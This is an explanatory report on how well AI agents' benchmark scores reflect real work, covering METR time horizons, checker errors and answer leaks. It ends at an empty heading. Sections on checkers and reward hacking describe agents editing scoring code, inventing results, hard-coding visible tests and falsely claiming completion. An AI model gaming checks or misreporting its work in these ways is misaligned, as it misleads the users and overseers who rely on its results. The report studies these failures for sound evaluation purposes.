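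An agent that usually succeeds at least once in several attempts may still not succeed every time. On 17 problems in the computer simulation of physical structures, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 5 would succeed at least once in three attempts 96.5% of the time, but in all three only 77.1% of the time. On one group of 48 data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 37.5% of the tasks and in all three on 33.3%. The gap is much smaller, mostly because the agent failed the same tasks all three times.

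Customer-service tasks, where Rabanser and colleagues saw the most progress, continue to give the best results. *GRADUS* (2026) tested agents on the successor to τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% and succeeded in all three attempts on 82% of tasks. GPT-4o averaged 61% in 2024 on different tasks, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large for the change in tasks to explain by itself.

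An agent's measured consistency may also change when the whole experiment is repeated. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of 50 tasks whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% for a GPT model to 46% for Claude Sonnet. In a separate series of runs on 87 tasks, including the same 50, Sonnet's share was only 25%. At that rate, its results would have varied on about 13 of the 50 tasks, but they varied on 23. A company that wants to know how consistent an agent is on its own work may therefore need more than one round of five runs.

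## Benchmarks that measure how long a task agents can finish

Repeated runs measure how often an agent completes the tasks a tester chose, but not how it would do on a job twice as long. METR, whose data Ord and Zhao used for the curves described earlier, addresses this by estimating time horizons, usually for success rates of 50% and 80%. METR's chart of these horizons is probably the most widely shared graph of AI progress, and people inside and outside METR have spent much of 2026 arguing over how much can be concluded from it.

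### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with the 170 tasks that Ord later analysed. These are five of them:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
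| 56 minutes | write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

METR first hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them over more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For times of one, two and four hours, the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes and the geometric mean is 2 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

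Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and software marked each run as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so every doubling of a task's length reduces the odds by the same factor. Setting the odds to 4 to 1 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

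In the 2025 results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 is a typical example:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often think it means the agent can work alone for that long. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent also won't succeed half the time on every two-hour task, as the example of GPT-5 showed.

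The horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within programming, length doesn't always predict difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with the models' success. A METR researcher writes in the same note that he still doesn't know why.

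### The trend from 2019 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period the longest horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

To see what had improved, the researchers read a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its 31 failures, while the newer o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1 could do more of the tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

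In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend:

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures from 2019 match partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. Individual estimates changed a good deal. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the late-2023 GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The estimated growth rate of horizons therefore depends on the choice of tasks and, even more, on the starting year.

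METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The working-week figure presumably refers to the 50% horizon. The doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the January estimates from 2023 and from 2024, so growth has apparently neither stalled nor sharply accelerated.

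Forecasts from the trend vary more than its steadiness would suggest. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that agents would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives September 2028 with a linear trend and November 2027 with a quadratic one. For a 125-year horizon, the linear trend gives July 2032 and the quadratic trend gives December 2029. Both of the paper's dates for the one-month horizon may already be too late, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow from 40 hours to 167 in a little over seven months.

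### Tasks that need judgment

A coding agent may learn of a mistake within seconds from a failed test, but an agent that designs an experiment may get no useful feedback until a researcher reads the design. The November update included tasks of this second kind, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

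Press accounts of the test-design task disagree. Newsroom America quotes METR as rating Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These two reports are consistent if a design can reach METR's bar without being good enough to use. Faisal's claim that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment is too strong for test design, given METR's rating.

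Nobody can yet plot these results as a trend like the one for software. People have to grade each answer, which is slow, and they may disagree about what counts as good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### How few long tasks there are

An agent's 50% horizon depends most on tasks of about that length. As agents improved, METR began to run out of tasks that were long enough. Of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 had an estimated length of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours.

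In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She abandoned that forecast as too low, but she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and relies more on a count of solved tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably.

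A few tasks could change the estimate substantially. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon without the 34 public tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the small number of long tasks. Training on the public tasks could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

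### The shape of the curve

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very easy tasks affect the estimate for very hard ones. The curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, but agents occasionally fail them. The fit can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

In METR's March note, the author changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

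The author then tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable ones varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and generally stayed within METR's published interval. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The method that predicted best gave every agent the same slope, which suggests METR's separate slopes for each agent partly reflect noise.

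In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible curve called a spline, estimated from the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

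For an AI, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder than a 3-minute one, so a fairly small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so part of the growth between them required less improvement than METR's chart makes it appear. This matters less for current agents, whose horizons are well past the range where difficulty rises little with task length. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version of METR's method.

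Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question what a given increase means. They recommend publishing the conversion from time to difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. METR had already partly agreed, writing in its January note that a spline would be better. It did not use one because it wanted a method that people could easily understand and had too few tasks to fit many more parameters. Nguyen and Fithian got around the shortage of tasks by fitting one spline for all the models together.

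It is also unclear whether an 80% horizon refers to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, which an agent completes 99%, 80% and 20% of the time. The agent has an 80% chance on the middle kind but only a 66% chance on a random task. The post takes METR's figure to be roughly the one for a task of average difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian define it as an average over all tasks of that length, which seems the better reading because METR fits a single curve to the pooled results. The average is also what a user needs if they can't tell easy tasks from hard ones in advance.

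### Errors in the human times

The human task times are also noisy. In a March note, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The published intervals don't account for this error in the task lengths.

In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) traced this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

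If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every agent's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be. Correcting the error would reduce GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to one and o3's from 110 minutes to 55, but the ratio between them would stay the same, and so would the number of doublings.

Another difficulty is that METR calculates a task's length only from successful human attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had acknowledged in its January note that including them would increase the estimated task lengths, but explained that people often failed for reasons unrelated to length.

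Other errors have the opposite effect and can make horizons look too long. When estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. METR's March note suggests that correcting for this could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The two corrections might roughly cancel out.

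Only an error that changes with task length could seriously distort the doubling time. If METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. METR's January note attributes a similar concern to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. Most of the long tasks have no human completion times, so a consistent error in estimating them could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

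### Tidy tasks

These statistical corrections do not show whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that software can score, but most jobs also involve colleagues, past decisions and unwritten goals.

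METR's own experiments support part of this criticism. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but they improved at similar rates on both. The tidiness of the suite therefore seems to inflate estimates of how long a task agents can finish more than estimates of how fast that length is growing. Even METR's messier tasks are probably neater than much real work, because software has to score them.

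In a second experiment, METR tested how much knowing a project matters. It timed maintainers and outside contractors making real changes to METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A job that takes a maintainer 20 minutes might therefore count as a task of between 100 minutes and 6 hours. The agent in the earlier table, which has a two-hour horizon, would have a 54% chance of completing the job at the short end of that range and a 28% chance at the long end. For this reason, METR advises readers to interpret a horizon in terms of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

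METR's January note adds a reason to expect this problem to persist. AI companies can train models on almost any task that software can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to favour the skills they have trained. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with internal records from OpenAI and Google, which also suggest that agents manage much shorter tasks in everyday work.

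### Comparing agents with people

A different criticism is that METR's chart makes agents look worse than they are, because people fail long tasks too. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper succeeded, so an agent that completes half of the eight-hour tasks may be doing better than the people METR hired. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares agents with people's success rates instead of a fixed 50% or 80%, and argues that the fixed rates probably understate progress towards human-level performance.

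The strange number in that title is less surprising once the two curves are set side by side. Suppose people complete half of the 90-minute tasks and a fifth of the 12-hour tasks, roughly as in METR's data. Their curve is then shallower than that of the two-hour agent in the earlier table. The agent does better than people on short tasks and worse on long ones, and its human-relative horizon is the length at which the curves cross. With the agent's slope held fixed, the crossing point moves as follows:

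| Agent's 50% horizon | Length at which it matches people |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 2 hours | 5 hours 24 minutes |
| 4 hours | 118 hours |

Doubling the 50% horizon multiplies the human-relative horizon by about 22, because the human-relative horizon is the task length at which two nearly parallel curves cross. This also makes the measure fragile, since a slight change in either curve's slope can move the crossing point from days to centuries, and METR has almost no data on tasks that long.

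The human baseline is also weak. METR's contractors worked under time pressure on unfamiliar material, and some failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. An employee with a week available and someone to ask would probably succeed more often. The post's author agrees that METR needs better human data, but argues that a stronger baseline would only move the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026. The comparison with people is a fair response to the claim that a 50% success rate is poor in itself, but it is less useful to a manager, who needs to know how many of the results will be right.

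### What a 50% or 80% success rate is worth

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and an agent attempts it at negligible cost. The user checks the result and, if it is wrong, does the job by hand. If checking always gives the right verdict, the user can expect to spend c + (1 − p) × 8 hours, where c is the time needed to check and p is the agent's success rate:

| Agent's success rate | Checking takes 1 hour | Checking takes 5 hours |
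|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours | 6.6 hours |

Delegating saves time whenever checking takes less than p times the length of the job. For someone with a good test suite, a 50% success rate is valuable, and even 20% might be. A second attempt after a failure would reduce the 5 hours in the table to 3.5 if the attempts were independent, but it helps less in practice because agents fail some tasks on every attempt.

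The savings also don't grow in proportion to the horizon. METR warned in a January note that an agent with twice the horizon doesn't do twice as much of the work. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

A user who can't check an agent's results has to accept the wrong ones along with the right ones. Using the agent is then worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong result is less than p/(1 − p) times the benefit of a right one, where p is the success rate. The harm must be smaller than the benefit at a 50% success rate, but can be up to four times as large at 80% and up to 49 times at 98%. A 50% success rate might be enough for listing product name ideas, while even 98% might not be enough for changing a payroll system. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more,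 because failures have serious consequences and results are hard to check.

Agents reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. When Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon was a little over one hour. METR estimated in a January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

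## Whether passing an automatic check means the work is right

Agents produce far more work than people can read, so most of their scores come from automatic checkers. A checker may accept bad work because its tests miss a fault, because the agent tailored the work to the tests, or because the agent found the answers. It may also reject good work because it contains a mistake of its own. Researchers have measured errors of each kind, and some are large enough to halve or double a score.

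### Code that passes its tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench bugs that developers screened for fairness. An agent's repair passes if the project's tests succeed afterwards. Those tests don't measure readability, and they may miss damage to parts of the program they don't cover.

In another March note, METR (2026) compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The repairs covered 95 of the 500 bugs and came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each repair.

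Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The maintainers turned down between half and two thirds of the AI repairs that passed the tests, and the adjusted figure is still about half.

Some of their objections concerned style, such as code that was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the repair broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

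METR doesn't interpret this result as a limit on what the agents could do, because each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally can. But someone who saw a 60% score should have expected these agents to close nearer 30% of bugs unaided.

METR does not appear to have repeated the review with newer models, but two later benchmarks apply a similar standard. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote the criteria for accepting a change. Claude Opus 4.8 met those criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) uses a panel of models to judge whether solutions are "tasteful", and three leading models tied for first place at 34.7%. In both benchmarks, a failure presumably can mean either that the code doesn't work or that it works but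 reads badly, so the scores don't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

### Fitting the work to the visible examples

If an agent can see some of its tests but not others, the difference between its scores on the two sets helps show how far it has tailored its work to the visible ones. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used this method on tasks in which one agent builds another.

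Ten of the tasks required building a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or answers questions about a database. The model building the agent received the full written requirements and two example cases. It could submit up to ten versions, and received a score and comments on the examples each time. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, and a model graded the results against a list of criteria. Five models attempted each task once, for 50 attempts in total.

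In 11 of the 50 attempts, the last score on the visible examples was at least 90 out of 100. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a high score on the visible examples did not indicate that an agent would work for its customer.

One of the 11 was a database agent built by Qwen3.6, a small open model. Its program looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written specially for them. Over ten rounds, its score on the examples rose from 38 to as high as 99. On the hidden cases, five of the six runs stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type", and the sixth queried a table that didn't exist.

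Twenty of the 50 attempts scored zero on the hidden cases:

| Builder | Average hidden score | Zero scores, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.3 | 8 |

Most of these zeros probably came from programs that didn't run rather than from wrong answers. The scoring rules give zero to any case where the agent crashes, runs out of time or delivers nothing readable. Of 270 hidden runs with a recorded trajectory, 139 ended in an error, 15 timed out and three broke another of these rules. Some agents failed to parse the request, and others tried to install software in a folder they couldn't write to. In many of the slower failures, the agent's own check rejected its output and the agent reported the problem, which is much better than delivering a bad result.

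The fall from above 90 to 9.9 exaggerates the effect of tailoring, because the hidden cases also tested requirements that the examples left out. Five other tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The builder improved an existing agent in these tasks, and the chosen version gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of that difference is luck, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. But Wang and colleagues found agents specialised to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 attempts. The main comparison included no Claude or GPT-6 models, so the leading agents of late 2026 may do better.

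### Finding the answers

An agent with a browser and a command line may be able to find the answers to its test. Princeton's team audited the harness it had used for GAIA and found three ways in which this could happen:

| Leak | Repair |
|---|---|
| A file named `input.json` held each question with its answer, in a folder the agent could open | remove the answer from the file |
| The paths of attached files included the words "GAIA" and "benchmark" | rename the paths |
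| Public websites hosted copies of the questions and answers | block the common copies |

The agent could tell from the file paths which benchmark to search for, even though the paths contained no answers. The team found many runs in which an agent went straight to a known copy of the benchmark. Blocking the whole web would have prevented this, but many GAIA questions require a search.

The audit also found faults that had lowered scores. For example, a missing piece of software made the agent fail every task that came with an Excel spreadsheet. The two kinds of fault partly cancel out in an average, which makes both harder to notice.

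Coding benchmarks have a similar problem because their bugs come from public projects that have since fixed them. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents could find the official repair in the project's saved history or download it from the internet. The center has since hidden the history. Hiding it doesn't help when a model has seen the repair in its training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives this as one reason for abandoning that benchmark in February.

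### Mistakes in the checker

On the airline part of τ-bench, the checker made agents look worse than they were. Rabanser and colleagues credit Cuadron and colleagues with finding errors in 24 of its 50 tasks in 2025. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reached a similar total before they learned of that work. They found 25 faulty tasks:

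- nine in which the expected answer broke the airline's own rules
- eight with ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer
- eight with mistakes in the database or the grading

Removing these faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents passed all five attempts at a faulty task less than 2% of the time. About half of the benchmark was therefore almost impossible to pass reliably, however good the agent.

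Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. This is a sensible way to find checkers that reject good work, but it would miss checkers that accept bad work, so the corrected score could still be too high.

Faulty marking also distorts measures other than accuracy. If an agent completes a booking correctly and gives a confidence of 95%, a wrong answer key makes the agent look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration scores improved noticeably on the corrected tasks.

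In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let incomplete work pass. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 34.1% that way. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

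By then, the best model had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. Even if it had solved every sound task, 8 to 14 percentage points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes may have been correct work that the tests happened to accept, but it's impossible to tell how many from the score alone.

### Agents that finish with the wrong result

Outside a benchmark there may be no tests for the job at all, so a company may only know that the agent finished and handed something in. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, measured how little this reveals. Four models attempted 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects, with five runs per bug in a simple harness:

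| Model | Runs that submitted a repair | Runs that passed the tests | Bugs with five submissions and no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures. Nothing crashes, and the agent submits a plausible but wrong repair every time. These cases account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs but only 16% of Gemini's, partly because Gemini often stopped without submitting anything, which at least alerts the user. "Confident" here means that the agent submitted a repair, not that it gave a confidence rating like those Rabanser and colleagues collected.

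Repeating the task does not protect against this kind of failure, because an agent that misreads a bug report tends to misread it the same way each time. Mehta found that wrong repairs of the same bug shared far more code than repairs of different bugs. That comparison is biased toward this explanation, since any two repairs of one bug are likely to edit the same lines. Mehta also found eight bugs that no model ever fixed and attributes those failures to misleading reports. Some of these bugs may instead have tests that reject valid repairs, given the flaws that OpenAI found in the same benchmark.

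In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct repair before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. Every model edited the already correct code in 60–90% of its runs. Only GPT-5 often recognised that there was nothing to do, in 40% of its runs. Extra instructions made little difference on the original task. GPT-5 passed the tests in 44.4% of runs without them, 46.0% when it had to explain the bug first, and 44.0% when it had to write a failing test first.

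An agent's closing message is also weak evidence, though admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of success. Wang and colleagues compared builders' final reports with the records of what they had done. Nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion contradicted the record, and in four of those nine the builder vouched for code it had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial failure contradicted the record.

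Newer models have the same problem in SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. A single missing requirement can leave an assignment unfinished. A Russian news report, *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026), says that 31% of the tasks that agents marked as done failed the tests.

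### Training against a checker

When a checker accepts wrong results, reinforcement learning strengthens the habits that produced them. If writing a special case for a test is easier than fixing the bug, a model may learn to write special cases. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Finished models behave in ways this explanation predicts. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from several testing organisations in which agents changed the scoring code to report success, returned fixed answers or copied a repair from a project's later history. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent using DeepSeek-V3 that had to reproduce a published result by running its code. When the script failed, the agent edited the file to insert invented numbers.

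In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that builders tailored their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 attempts to improve an agent and 13 of 33 attempts to add features to existing software. These rates are high partly because the builders could see their scores and submit again. But on one office-work benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the visible types of task, which the agent selected by keyword, despite an explicit rule against hard-coding the visible cases. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

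None of this proves that training caused the behaviour, since people also take such shortcuts and models learn from what people write. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training, with both flawed and sound checkers. But some checkers would almost certainly reward cheating. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The checkers ran their tests in a place the agent could modify, then accepted the output.

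### Repairs and their costs

The study by Wang and colleagues shows that hidden tests expose work tailored to the visible ones, but someone has to write the hidden tests and keep them secret. That study needed 365 hidden cases for 25 tasks. Hiding every example would also make the work worse. On two of the tasks, giving the builder two visible examples instead of none raised its score on the hidden tests by about 30 points, while four examples did no better than two. Asking the builder to invent more tests raised the score on one task from 39.2 to 48.9, a difference that chance could explain, and hardly changed the score on the other.

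**Testing the checker** takes less work. Zhang and colleagues ran official checkers on attempts whose quality they already knew, such as a correct solution, an empty one and one with a step missing. They discarded tasks whose checkers misjudged these attempts. Software can produce most such attempts, but people still have to settle disputed verdicts. The method finds only the checker mistakes that the chosen attempts trigger.

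Zhang and colleagues also had a model write new checkers, and compared the results with those of the official checkers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their best system scored 0.79 on the successor to τ-bench and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. When the system produced a working checker, the checker's most common mistake was to reject correct work, which wastes effort but is safer than accepting bad work.

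Human review can find faults that nobody thought to test for, but it needs people who know the subject. In OpenAI's audit, five engineers examined each of 286 suspect tasks. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs that their projects had already accepted, so one opinion is often not enough. A company can save money by reviewing a random sample. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen passes are wrong, the true share of wrong passes is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough for many decisions about whether to trust the checker.

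Wang and colleagues learned very little from reading finished code without running it. With Qwen3.6 excluded, a model that reviewed the source gave an average of 44.2 points to agents that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 to the rest.

Reading an agent's trajectory, the full record of its run, shows how it reached its result. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the trajectory of each τ-bench run and a written procedure for judging it, then checked the flagged tasks by hand. They also counted how often an agent broke the rules because a customer kept pressing it to. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar.

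A long trajectory can run to a million tokens, and the judging model may have to read it several times while the researchers refine their procedure. People must also label a sample, because the judging model also makes mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this still costs less than running the agent again, since the agent processes its history at every step. Many companies are reluctant to publish trajectories, which may contain trade secrets or private data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should at least publish the results of its audits and a second score on the tasks that passed them.

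## Public demonstrations and long unattended runs

A public demonstration is usually one success that somebody chose to publish, such as a working program or a new theorem, whereas a benchmark score comes with a count of failures. A demonstration proves that an agent can do the task, which is sometimes enough. A mathematician, for example, needs only one correct proof, however many failed attempts came before it. But a demonstration gives little idea of how often the agent succeeds, how much the success cost or how much people helped. If a developer publishes only the best of 50 runs, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will usually look the same as one that never fails.

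### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out. The user gave the agent a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals. The harness combined these with a list of commands, such as searching the web or saving a file, and GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command to run. The harness ran the command, added the result to the prompt and told the model to choose the next one. AutoGPT thus prompted itself, although by default it waited for the user to approve each command.

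AutoGPT's code was free, anyone with a paid OpenAI account could run it, and it soon topped GitHub's list of trending projects. Users set it to work on market research and podcast outlines. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. It probably helped AutoGPT spread that users saw a plausible plan within a minute or so, long before they could tell whether the plan would work.

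AutoGPT often failed at its tasks. Users reported that it repeated sub-tasks it had already done and lost sight of the objective. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited context window. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. It was also expensive. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output, so 50 calls with 7,000 tokens in and 1,000 out cost $13.50, even if most of them repeated earlier work.

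### The Navier–Stokes proof

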